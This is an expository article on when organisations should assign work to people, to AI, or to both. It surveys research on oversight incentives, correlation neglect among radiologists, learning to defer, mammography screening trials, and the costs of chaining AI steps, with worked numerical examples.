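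It can be sensible for people to check an AI's work less carefully when the AI is good. Suppose each check takes an employee five minutes. If the AI is wrong once in 20 cases, the employee finds an error about every 100 minutes. If it is wrong once in 500, they find one about every 42 hours. Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that motivating careful inspection therefore costs more as AI improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, also from Wharton Human AI Research, explains that a firm might then rationally use the AI unchecked and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. This conclusion comes from economic reasoning about pay and effort. In a real workplace, how steeply the cost rises would depend on how much staff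 care about the work for other reasons.

### Counting shared information twice

A person who checks an AI's estimate diligently and takes it seriously can still make it less accurate if both have drawn on the same evidence and the person treats their agreement as independent confirmation. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. In the statistical model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own judgement, even though both were based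 on the same X-ray.

Double-counting can leave radiologists worse off than they would be without AI. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight can't do this on its own, though it can leave the pair performing worse than the AI alone.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, set out the mechanism mathematically. The task is to estimate an unknown number. Everyone starts from the same rough estimate, and the person and the AI then each receive a signal, which is an average of some clues from a common pool. Four quantities describe the situation:

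- *p*, the precision of the starting estimate. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher means more accurate.
- *h*, the precision of the person's signal.
- *a*, the precision of the AI's signal, which measures its ability.
- λ, the overlap, which is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. At 0, everything the AI brings is new to the person, and at 1, nothing is.

The person knows how precise each signal is but believes that the two are independent. They therefore average the starting estimate and both signals, weighting each by its precision, which would be correct if λ were 0. With T = p + h + a, the average squared errors are:

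person alone = 1 / (p + h)

AI alone = 1 / (p + a)

person with AI = 1 / T + 2λa / T²

1/T is the error the person thinks they are making. The second term is the extra error from the overlap between the person's clues and the AI's, partly because the AI adds less new information and partly because the person counts the shared clues twice.

In this example, p = 1, h = 1, a = 1.6 and λ = 0.5. If each clue has a precision of 0.2, the person has five clues, the AI has eight, and they share four.

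| Who estimates | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Person alone | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.385 |
| Person with AI, double-counting | 0.401 |
| Person with AI, allowing correctly for the overlap | 0.375 |

The person believes the joint error is 0.278, but it is actually 0.401. This is higher than the AI's error when it works alone, even though the two signals together contain enough information to do better than the AI.

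Suppose the analyst and the AI are estimating how many of every hundred cancellations came from a price rise. The true answer is 10, and so is the starting estimate, which carries the weight of five clues. By bad luck, the four shared clues average 12, while all the others point to 10. The analyst's five clues then average 11.6 and the AI's eight average 11. Alone, the analyst arrives at 10.80 and the AI at 10.62. When the analyst combines everything, she counts the four misleading clues twice and gets 10.89, which is further from the truth than either estimate alone. Counting each clue once would have given 10.57.

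The best arrangement changes at two levels of AI ability. The person does better with the AI than without it when

a > (p + h)(2λ − 1)

which always holds if less than half of the AI's information is familiar. The AI does better alone than with the person when

a > [h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] / 4λ

For p = h = 1, these formulas give:

| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Mixed is best | AI alone is best |
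| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Never | a up to 2.56 | a above 2.56 |
| 0.5 | Never | a up to 1.41 | a above 1.41 |
| 0.6 | a below 0.40 | a from 0.40 to 1.21 | a above 1.21 |
| 0.8 | a below 1 | Never | a above 1 |

The AI in the example, at 1.6, is above the threshold of 1.41. As overlap grows, the range in which mixed work is best shrinks from both ends, and with these values it disappears at an overlap of 0.75. From that point, the organisation does best to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

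Amin and colleagues conclude that AI-only work eventually performs best if AI keeps improving and people keep making this mistake. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never make the AI less accurate, but even that person would eventually have nothing to add. For example, at an overlap of 0.5, an AI with a precision of 2 has ten clues, including all five of the person's.

It is less certain how common this mistake is than how much harm it would do. The same researchers tested a version of the model on the ChatBench data and could reject the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap completely. The overlap was small, at about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, and the workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so the main problem on those exam questions was overruling the AI. The two errors can offset each other, because someone who discounts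 the AI's signal does less damage by counting it twice.

Another experiment casts doubt on the model's assumption that people count an AI's agreement as fresh evidence, which should make them surer when it agrees. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants who already put the chance of "over 21" above roughly 62% hardly moved, on average, when the AI also said "over 21". They moved most when it contradicted a firm belief. Two simpler rules fitted these reactions better than a Bayesian model with correlation neglect. In one, people find the nearest belief that is compatible with the advice and move part of the way towards it. The thresholds above are therefore best treated as an illustration of how overlap can hurt, and an organisation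 would need to measure its own staff before using them to set a cut-off.

### Why a weaker AI can be the better partner

If the AI in the worked example is replaced with one that has a precision of only 1 but whose clues are all new to the person, the new AI has an error of 0.500 alone, compared with 0.385 for the stronger AI. With the person, the error falls to 0.333. This is lower than the stronger AI's error alone, and lower than the 0.375 that the stronger AI would reach with a person who made no mistakes. Any independent AI with a precision above 0.6, which is equivalent to three clues compared with the stronger AI's eight, is more accurate with the person than the stronger AI is alone.

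Independent evidence is especially valuable when the thing to detect is rare. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%. If both had read the same scan in the same way, the second flag would add almost no information.

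A company that picks the AI with the best benchmark score may therefore pick the wrong assistant. Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the radiology experiment, made this point in the Wharton discussion, and Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss. The idea still needs a direct test. In the ChatBench data, GPT-4o was both the stronger model and the one with less overlap, so the data don't show which model to choose when strength and independence conflict. An analyst could easily try the idea by giving the AI customer calls she hasn't heard instead of the spreadsheet she has already studied.

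### Would it help to let the AI lead?

In nearly all of these experiments, the person received the AI's answer and decided what to do with it. Perhaps the losses come from that arrangement and would disappear if the AI directed the work and asked people only for what they can add.

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built such a system. The AI breaks a task into steps and calls on the person much as AI agents call on software, using a profile of the person's abilities, knowledge and decision-making authority. For example, it might ask the person to choose between cost and comfort, then apply that choice to the rest of the plan. Each of the 32 participants worked once with this system and once with an ordinary chat assistant that they directed themselves. Both systems used GPT-4o and had the same limits on time and turns. Half the participants planned trips under a budget and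 other constraints, and half outlined stories.

| | AI leads | Person leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planning, accuracy | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story writing, automatic score | 68.4 | 58.6 |

Human raters also preferred the stories from the AI-led sessions, and the people who wrote them reported less mental effort. One participant complained of the "management burden" of directing the assistant, and some felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance.

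These are sizeable gains over person-led work, but Tang and colleagues didn't test the AI without a person, so their study can't show that calling on people beats leaving them out. The reply depends on that claim for tasks where the AI is stronger. It's also hard to credit the gains to AI leadership alone, because the AI-led system had its own rules for guiding and encouraging participants. The true advantage may well be smaller, since the study had 16 people per task and the paper reports only significant results.

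An AI that leads also has to know when the person is worth asking. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small maze in which a language model and a person each controlled a figure, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. On each turn, the model chose whether to move its own figure or give the move to the person. Four of the paper's authors served as the human players in 480 games.

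Three of the four models could solve almost every maze alone. When their own route was shorter or the routes were equal, they nearly always moved first. When the person's route was two steps shorter, they gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone and wasn't selective about when to let the person move first. It did so in 42.5% of games when the person's route was shorter, and in 55% when the routes were equal.

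So a capable model can choose when to involve a person, at least when a map shows who is closer. But the person in the maze contributed little besides a position on the board. The models saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the nearby part, and no model opened a game by letting the person choose a move without recommending a direction. The person also didn't lead in any version. In radiology, the person's advantage is often knowing a fact about the patient that the AI has no record of, so the AI would have to ask for it without knowing it exists.

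The best evidence for the reply is still the physical therapy experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis, where the AI made more accurate assessments with the therapists' feedback than without it. The therapists could add what they had noticed but could not overrule the AI's final answer.

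## When should a case go to AI alone or to a person alone?

An organisation can split its cases so that AI alone decides some and people alone decide others, instead of putting both on every case. A common way to do this is selective automation, in which AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on how the strengths of people and AI vary from case to case, and on how much time people have, because an hour spent checking easy cases isn't available for hard ones.

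### Splitting cases when human time is limited

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, model this choice for judgment tasks such as classifying images. They distinguish two kinds of complementarity between people and AI. Between-task complementarity means that people are better at some tasks and AI at others, so dividing the tasks improves results, which favours AI-only work. Within-task complementarity means that people and AI hold different useful information about the same task, so combining them can improve results, which favours mixed work.

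In the model, the value of mixed work depends on how well people tell good advice from bad. Let *r* be the chance that someone who would have been wrong alone adopts correct advice, and *s* the chance that someone who would have been right alone adopts wrong advice. If the person alone is right with probability H and the AI with probability A, then

mixed accuracy = A × [H + r(1 − H)] + (1 − A) × H(1 − s)

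The best mode follows from the AI's odds of being right, A/(1 − A), divided by the person's, H/(1 − H). If *r* is larger than *s*, the person alone is best when this ratio is below s/r, and the AI alone is best when it is above (1 − s)/(1 − r). Mixed work is best in between. For a person who is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| r | s | Person alone is best | Mixed is best | AI alone is best |
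| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | AI accuracy below 66% | 66% to 74% | Above 74% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | AI accuracy below 50% | 50% to 84% | Above 84% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | AI accuracy below 37% | 37% to 90% | Above 90% |

If *r* and *s* are equal, the person can't tell good advice from bad, and mixed work does no better than choosing at random between the person's answer and the AI's.

How many tasks should go to the AI alone or to a person alone depends on between-task complementarity, the extent to which the person and the AI are good at different tasks. Fügener and colleagues compare a person whose accuracy closely follows the AI's with one whose accuracy hardly does. On tasks where the AI is right 90% of the time, the first person is right 82% of the time and the second 58%. On tasks where the AI is right only 20% of the time, the first is right 26% of the time and the second 44%.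 The gaps between the person's accuracy and the AI's are much wider for the second person, so more tasks should go to that person alone or to the AI alone.

These thresholds don't account for the value of a person's time. In an extension, Fügener and colleagues gave AI-only work a bonus for freeing a person to do something else. When the bonus was equivalent to 10 percentage points of accuracy and the person's accuracy closely followed the AI's, AI alone became best on almost every task, including tasks where the person was somewhat more accurate. Mixed work remained best only for people who were very good at judging advice.

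Suppose the subscription company has 100 hours of staff time to sort 1,000 cancellation messages by reason. A person needs six minutes per message, with or without the AI's suggestion.

| Type of message | Number | AI alone | Mixed | Person alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 600 | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Ambiguous | 250 | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| Hard | 150 | 40% | 52% | 60% |

A person who spends 30 minutes on a hard message can also look up the account and phone the customer, which raises accuracy from 60% to 84%.

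| Arrangement | Messages sorted correctly | Staff hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone on everything | 830 | 100 |
| AI alone on everything | 842 | 0 |
| Mixed work on everything | 868 | 100 |
| Best mode for each type, six minutes per message | 892 | 40 |
| The same, with the 60 freed hours spent on hard messages | 928 | 100 |

The final arrangement gets 98 more messages right than people working alone. Of these, 42 come from giving routine messages to AI, 20 from showing people the AI's suggestion on ambiguous ones, and 36 from the extra time on hard ones. If the company required a person to check every routine message, it would have no spare hours and would get 880 right. Most of the drop would be on hard messages, which the rule doesn't cover, so a manager who looked only at routine messages would underestimate the loss.

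### The test on images

Fügener and colleagues tested their model with data from a 2019 experiment in which online workers each sorted 100 pictures into ten classes, such as breeds of dog. 146 worked alone, and 160 saw the recommendations of an image-recognition AI, which was right on 77 pictures. The researchers then simulated an organisation with enough staff for 100 human judgments, an average of one per picture, and used the AI's certainty to allocate them among the pictures.

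The best split gave the 64 easiest pictures to AI alone, each of the next 16 to one person with AI advice, and each of the 20 hardest to four or five people without AI. It was right on about 88% of pictures, compared with 80% for one person with AI on every picture, 77% for AI alone and 68% for one person alone.

Of the 19.5-point gain over people alone, 16.9 points came from AI replacing people and 3.0 from moving the freed people to harder pictures. Mixed work, in which AI advised people, reduced the gain by 0.4 points. In a version of the simulation with little between-task complementarity, mixed work supplied 7.2 of the 9.1 points gained, but giving every picture to AI gained 9.4. Dividing the pictures between AI and people relies on predicted accuracy, and prediction errors can cancel out a small advantage.

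The hardest pictures may have gone to groups without AI because AI advice removed the benefit of adding people. On pictures where the AI's estimated chance of being right was 30%, the fitted accuracy without AI advice was 53% for one person and 71% for five people combined. With AI advice, it was 46% for either one person or five, probably because people who see the same wrong suggestion tend to make the same mistake.

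Telling people how certain the AI was didn't make them much better at using it. A third group of 152 workers, who saw this information, gave less weight to wrong advice but also slightly less to correct advice, and the best split of cases barely changed.

This is good evidence for dividing these pictures between people and AI, but weaker evidence for dividing office work. The workers were not specialists, the AI was an older image classifier, and no organisation used the arrangement. The model's tasks are also independent, whereas in a workflow an error in one step can spoil the next.

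### Training a model to choose who decides

To split cases well, an organisation has to predict both the algorithm's error rate on each case and the human error rate on that case at each level of effort (*The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, 2019). A simple confidence threshold uses only the algorithm's error rate.

Suppose the company sends a message to a person whenever the AI's chance of being right is below 70%. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right on a garbled message and a person has a 45% chance, the message goes to the person when the AI should have kept it. The AI also keeps a sarcastic complaint that should have gone to a person, because its 85% chance of being right is above the cutoff, even though a person's chance is 95%.

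Learning to defer is a way to avoid both mistakes. Developers train a model on past cases for which they have the correct answer and a person's answer. For each case, the model can answer or defer to the person. It gets one penalty point if it answers wrongly, or if it defers and the person was wrong. Developers can also add a small penalty to each deferral for the person's time. A model that minimises its total penalty learns to defer when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the time penalty.

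Developers can also train a model to answer cases and, at the same time, to choose whether it or a person should decide each one. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) does this using logged human responses. A model with limited capacity can then concentrate on cases people find hard and do worse on cases it will pass to them anyway. Joint training helped most when the model's capacity was limited, so it may matter less for today's large general-purpose models.

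*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a decision maker assigns scarce places or resources to people. It proves that, with the system's best setting, the system and the decision maker together do at least as well on average as either alone. An organisation still has to find that setting from its own data.

Those data can be hard to get. If staff already see AI advice on every case, the company has no record of how they would have done alone. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which an organisation has a fixed budget for human checks but doesn't know how reliable the AI is on each task. Its algorithm uses the results of earlier checks to direct later ones to where people are most needed.

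### When confidence is a poor guide

Selective automation assumes that people do better than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that this can fail. They gave 1,886 questions from nine sources to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The AI's accuracy varied enormously between sources:

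| Source of questions | People, majority answer | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Hidden Agenda (detecting deception) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (detecting deception) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% |

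An organisation can't decide whether to let the AI work alone on a given kind of question if it knows only the AI's average accuracy. Even the AI's accuracy on that kind of question isn't enough, because the organisation also needs to know how well people do on it. The AI was wrong on four of every five questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but people did worse, so passing those questions to them would not have helped.

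Xu and colleagues then left out SimpleQA, where the AI was almost always right, and chose between the AI's answer and people's according to how confident each was. This routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. On 8.9% of questions the AI was wrong and people were right, so perfect routing could have gained almost nine points. But the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, and the rule found few of those questions.

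On the questions where the AI was least confident, people without help were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their score to 38.3%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The help mostly made people better at adopting correct suggestions, which the AI could have supplied without them.

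Splitting questions into parts and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about had mixed results. On the questions the AI was least confident about, it raised people's accuracy by 25 points for QuALITY, 18 for Humanity's Last Exam and 10 for FACTS Search. Accuracy was zero on all three deception datasets. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI broke down what the conversations were about instead of asking whether someone was being deceptive.

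These people were online participants, and specialists would presumably do better on the hard questions. Earlier work on fact-checking combined routing with targeted help for people and did outperform people or AI alone. The result on the image task was different because people were better than the AI on the pictures that were hard for it, whereas on most of these questions the same things were hard for both.

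### When a person can't tell the cases apart

A person deciding what to delegate faces a similar problem. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who can hand a decision to an AI without reviewing its choice. The person sees some features of a case and the AI sees others. Cases that look the same to the person form one category, which they either delegate or keep as a whole.

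Suppose an analyst handles 100 refund requests and gets 80% right, whatever the type. The AI gets 95% right on the 70 ordinary requests but only 40% on the other 30, where a colleague promised the customer something by phone. If the analyst can't tell the two kinds apart before delegating, she compares her 80% with the AI's average of 78.5% and keeps all 100. If she could, she would delegate the ordinary ones, and she and the AI would together get 90.5% right. Adding a field to the customer record that flags phone promises could improve accuracy more than a better AI would.

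Developers can also design the AI for the categories of task that people will delegate. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking agent. Users might never let it book business trips, because those depend on company rules that the agent doesn't have. The developer should then optimise it for personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business ones.

Suppose, for example, the agent must set the highest price worth paying for a ticket. It can see whether the market is normal or at its peak, but not whether the trip is personal or for business. The user knows the type of trip but not the state of the market. All four combinations are equally common.

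| Trip and market | Right price limit | User alone | Agent built for all trips | Agent built for personal trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal, normal | $200 | $300 | $400 | $200 |
| Personal, peak | $400 | $300 | $500 | $400 |
| Business, normal | $600 | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| Business, peak | $600 | $600 | $500 | $400 |

Greenwood and colleagues measure average squared error. By that measure, the agent built for all trips is the best possible agent working alone, with half the error of the other agent. But it does worse than the user on both types of trip, so the user never delegates to it. Instead, the user delegates personal trips to the other agent and books business trips alone, and together they get every price limit right. So here too, an AI that is weaker on its own can be the better partner, although the person never reviews its answers.

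Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the best teammate and the best standalone agent can be arbitrarily large. Finding the best teammate is computationally hard in general, though they give efficient methods for several special cases. A developer can also watch where people use the agent, retrain it for those categories and repeat. In simulations, this often worked quite well but didn't always find the best design. They assume users know the AI's average performance in each category, which is optimistic for a product that changes every few months.

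### Which mammograms does AI close alone?

The best field evidence on splitting cases comes from breast screening. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, though most show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

The AI in MASAI gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. Every exam therefore had a human reader. Lund University adds that the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so all the AI-supported readings were mixed work.

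AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That cut is about what one would expect from the rule for assigning readers, since *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams went to a single reader, which means roughly 1.1 readings per exam instead of 2.

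AI-supported screening could find more cancers and still be unsafe if the AI led radiologists to miss others. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but didn't establish that it was better.

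These results don't show that the single reader was unnecessary. In the comparison of AI versions mentioned above, the older version gave a score below 10 to 12.9% of the cancers detected at screening, and the newer version did so for 6.5%. If AI alone had closed every exam that scored below 10, no radiologist would have looked at those cancers.

A Spanish trial called AITIC came closer to AI-only reading. It included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. Under its AI strategy, exams that the AI classed as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes the AI, reports that every exam also went through standard double reading in parallel, so radiologists still read the low-risk exams.

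According to the trial's abstract on cancer.fr, the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading. If workload means the number of readings, the AI must have handled about 64% of exams alone, or some 20,000. The AI strategy also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, and the trial did not show that this increase was acceptably small.

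The extra cancer detections and recalls must have come from the exams that radiologists read with AI support, because an exam that AI closes as normal leads to no recall or diagnosis. Letting AI close exams could only save time or miss cancers. A screening programme could therefore adopt AI-supported reading without letting AI close exams and still get the extra detections, but radiologists would spend more time reading.

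| Trial | Exams AI closed with no human reader | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Change in workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MASAI | None | 6.4 and 5.0 | −44% |
| AITIC | Low-risk exams, within the AI strategy only | 7.3 and 6.3 | −63.6% |

Results were similar in Denmark and Germany, where radiologists also stayed involved. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while reading work fell by a third. In Germany, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomised women, so other differences may explain part of the gains.

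England began a much larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The evidence so far supports using AI to reduce the number of human readers from two to one, but there is much less evidence for removing the remaining reader.

### Keeping the AI's answer away from the reader

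A person and an AI can both contribute to a case without the person seeing the AI's answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read mammograms without knowing the AI's result. Exams that the AI scored above a set level went to a group discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

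*Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, compares several such arrangements in four medical studies. In one, called displacement, a person answers without seeing the AI's answer. If the two agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who sees neither answer, decides.

| Accuracy | Knee MRI | Heart traces (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
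| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Person sees the AI's answer from the start | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Person answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In every study, the best mixed arrangement beat both the person alone and AI alone, but in three studies another mixed arrangement did worse than AI alone. Displacement came first in three studies, though its lead on spine X-rays was too small to be sure of. Only the knee and heart studies compared displacement with the usual arrangement, in which the person sees the AI's answer from the start, and their results differ on which is better.

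Displacement gives the same result as a majority vote between the AI and two people. If their errors are independent, it beats the AI alone when two people are more often both right against a wrong AI than both wrong against a right one:

(1 − A) × H² > A × (1 − H)²

For displacement to work well with an AI that is right 70% of the time, people have to be right more than about 60% of the time. The readers of heart traces were right only 54% of the time, which explains why displacement did badly there. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people have to be right more than 81% of the time. Displacement will therefore suit fewer tasks as AI improves, because people will have to be very good at them.

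Displacement also takes more human time than having one person read each case. In the knee study, the first reader and the AI agreed on 68% of scans, so displacement would need about 1.32 human readings per scan.

Cabitza and colleagues simulated displacement rather than observing a clinical team that used it. They drew second opinions at random from answers that participants had already given. In a hospital that asked for a second opinion only after a disagreement, the second reader would know that the case was contested and might read it differently.

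## How does the order of the steps change who should do each one?

Whether AI should do a step depends partly on who does the steps next to it, because the steps of a job build on one another. If AI both fetches and analyses the customer records, the analyst can check the two together at the end. If she does the analysis herself, she has to check the records before she starts. In mammogram screening, by contrast, who reads one exam has no effect on the next, so a programme can decide separately who reads each one.

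*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026; last revised October 2026) turns this into an economic model. A piece of work is a fixed sequence of steps, and the firm has no output until all of them are complete. A manual step is human-only, and an augmented step is supervised work, in which a person checks the AI's result. In an automated step, AI passes its result unchecked to another AI step. Automated steps therefore occur only inside an AI chain, where a person checks only the final output.

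If the output fails the check, the AI runs the whole chain again until it succeeds. The expected staff time is

chain time = time to instruct the AI and check the last step ÷ product of the success rates of all steps in the chain

Adding a step to a chain makes the whole chain more likely to fail, but it doesn't add another check.

### A human-only step inside a chain

Suppose the subscription company now wants its report on cancellations every month. The question no longer changes, and nobody presents the results in person, so the five steps are these:

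| Step | Person's time without AI | Time to instruct and check AI, per attempt | AI success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch the records | 30 min | 10 min | 95% |
| Clean the records | 45 min | 12 min | 95% |
| Analyse them | 20 min | 18 min | 80% |
| Draft the report | 60 min | 25 min | 95% |
| Build the slides | 45 min | 20 min | 95% |

A person working without AI needs 200 minutes. The analysis alone takes a person 20 minutes, while checking the AI's attempts until one succeeds takes 18 ÷ 0.80 = 22.5 minutes. A manager who compared the two step by step would assign the analysis to a person, expecting to save 2.5 minutes.

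A single chain of all five steps succeeds 65.2% of the time, so it takes 20 ÷ 0.652 = 30.7 minutes. A rule that makes the analysis human-only splits this chain into two shorter ones, each of which succeeds 90.3% of the time.

| Staff time | One AI chain | Analysis human-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking the cleaned records | None | 13.3 min |
| Doing the analysis | None | 20.0 min |
| Checking the slides | 30.7 min | 22.2 min |
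| Total | 30.7 min | 55.5 min |

The rule adds a net 24.8 minutes a month. The analysis adds 20 minutes and the extra check adds 13.3, but the AI's lower failure rate in the second half saves 8.5 minutes of rechecking slides.

These figures assume that the analyst does the analysis herself. If the rule reserves it for a statistician, the analyst has to hand over the cleaned records and the statistician has to hand back the results. At five minutes each, the two handovers raise the total to 65.5 minutes. In Demirer and colleagues' model, how long a handover takes depends on when it happens. A finished design needs little explanation, but someone who takes over halfway through a piece of work has to reconstruct what the last person was thinking. Demirer and colleagues suggest that this is why professors wipe their own boards, since finding a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would cost more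 than the cleaner's lower wage saves.

If only the AI's analysis gets worse, giving that step to a person becomes worthwhile when the AI's success rate on it falls below 44%, or below 38% with the two handovers. Judged on its own, the analysis would go to a person at any success rate below 90%. Between 44% and 90%, then, judging each step separately would assign the analysis to a person, even though comparing whole workflows favors the AI.

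If the AI is equally unreliable at every step, there is also a range in which the best answer is to break the chain without giving the analysis to a person:

| AI success rate at every step | One chain | Two chains, with a check after cleaning | Analysis human-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 25.8 min | 36.6 min | 55.5 min |
| 85% | 45.1 min | 49.2 min | 64.3 min |
| 75% | 84.3 min | 68.7 min | 76.9 min |
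| 65% | 172.4 min | 101.2 min | 95.7 min |

One chain is best above about 82%, and two AI chains are best between about 68% and 82%. Having a person do the analysis is worthwhile only below 68%.

The same arithmetic means that a rule can add no time when a company adopts it but slow the work later. If the AI's success rate on the other steps is 95%, reserving the analysis for a human adds no time while the AI's success rate on the analysis is below 44%. Above that, the added time rises, reaching 31 minutes for an AI that never fails at the analysis. Demirer and colleagues show more generally that small improvements in AI save little until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then each further improvement saves more than before.

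These results depend on the final check catching every earlier error when someone looks at the slides. In practice, a chart can look sensible even when the AI has counted half the customers twice. If the slides can't reveal a bad analysis, the company could have AI do the first three steps, check the analysis, and then have AI do the last two. That takes 47.1 minutes, 16.4 more than the single chain but 8.4 less than the human-only rule. So even a company with good reason to distrust the long chain might do better to require a check on the analysis than to ban AI from doing it.

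In the model, each attempt also succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, an AI that misunderstands the company's definition of a cancellation will probably misunderstand it again, and rerunning the chain won't help. But a person who spots one broken step can often have the AI redo that step alone, so long chains take less work than the formula implies.

### Why a step that people do better may go to AI

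In the monthly report, the analysis joins the chain because a person doing it would create an extra check. AI can also take a step that isn't worth adding for its own sake, because it connects two others. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Person's time | Checking time per attempt | AI success rate | Cheaper in isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 25 | 25 | 95% | Person (25 against 26.3) |
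| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | Person (6 against 11.7) |
| After | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI (4.4 against 8) |

Assigning each step separately to a person or AI, whichever takes less time, takes 35.4 units of time in total. Having AI do all three steps in a chain takes 15.6, even though it fails at the middle step 70% of the time. Chaining only the last two steps would take longer than assigning them separately, 14.8 units instead of 10.4. Including the first step makes the chain worthwhile because AI does that step reliably, and chaining it saves a person the 25 units needed to do or check it.

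This result requires a neighbouring step that AI does well and a place to end the chain where the output is quick to check. If checking the last step took 12 units instead of 4, the firm would end the chain at the middle step and have a person do the last one, for a total of 20.3 units. If checking the middle step also took 12 units, every chain would take more than the 39 units that a person needs for all three steps. Demirer and colleagues also prove that raising AI's success rate on a step or its neighbours never moves that step from AI back to a person. A firm that reorganises around a chain therefore has no reason to undo it as AI improves, as long as checking and manual times stay the same.

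### Clustered and scattered steps

Two jobs with the same steps can gain very different amounts from AI. Another of Demirer and colleagues' examples has two easy steps, which take a person 8 units each, and two hard ones, which take 6 each. AI succeeds on 70% of its attempts at an easy step, and each attempt takes 6 units to check. On a hard step, it succeeds 30% of the time, and checking takes 3.5 units per attempt.

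If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the total cost is 28 units. An easy step would cost 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6 units with AI, compared with 8 without, and chaining it to a hard step would cost even more. If the two easy steps are adjacent, a single check covers both, and together they cost 6 ÷ 0.49 = 12.2 units with AI instead of 16 without. The total falls to 24.2.

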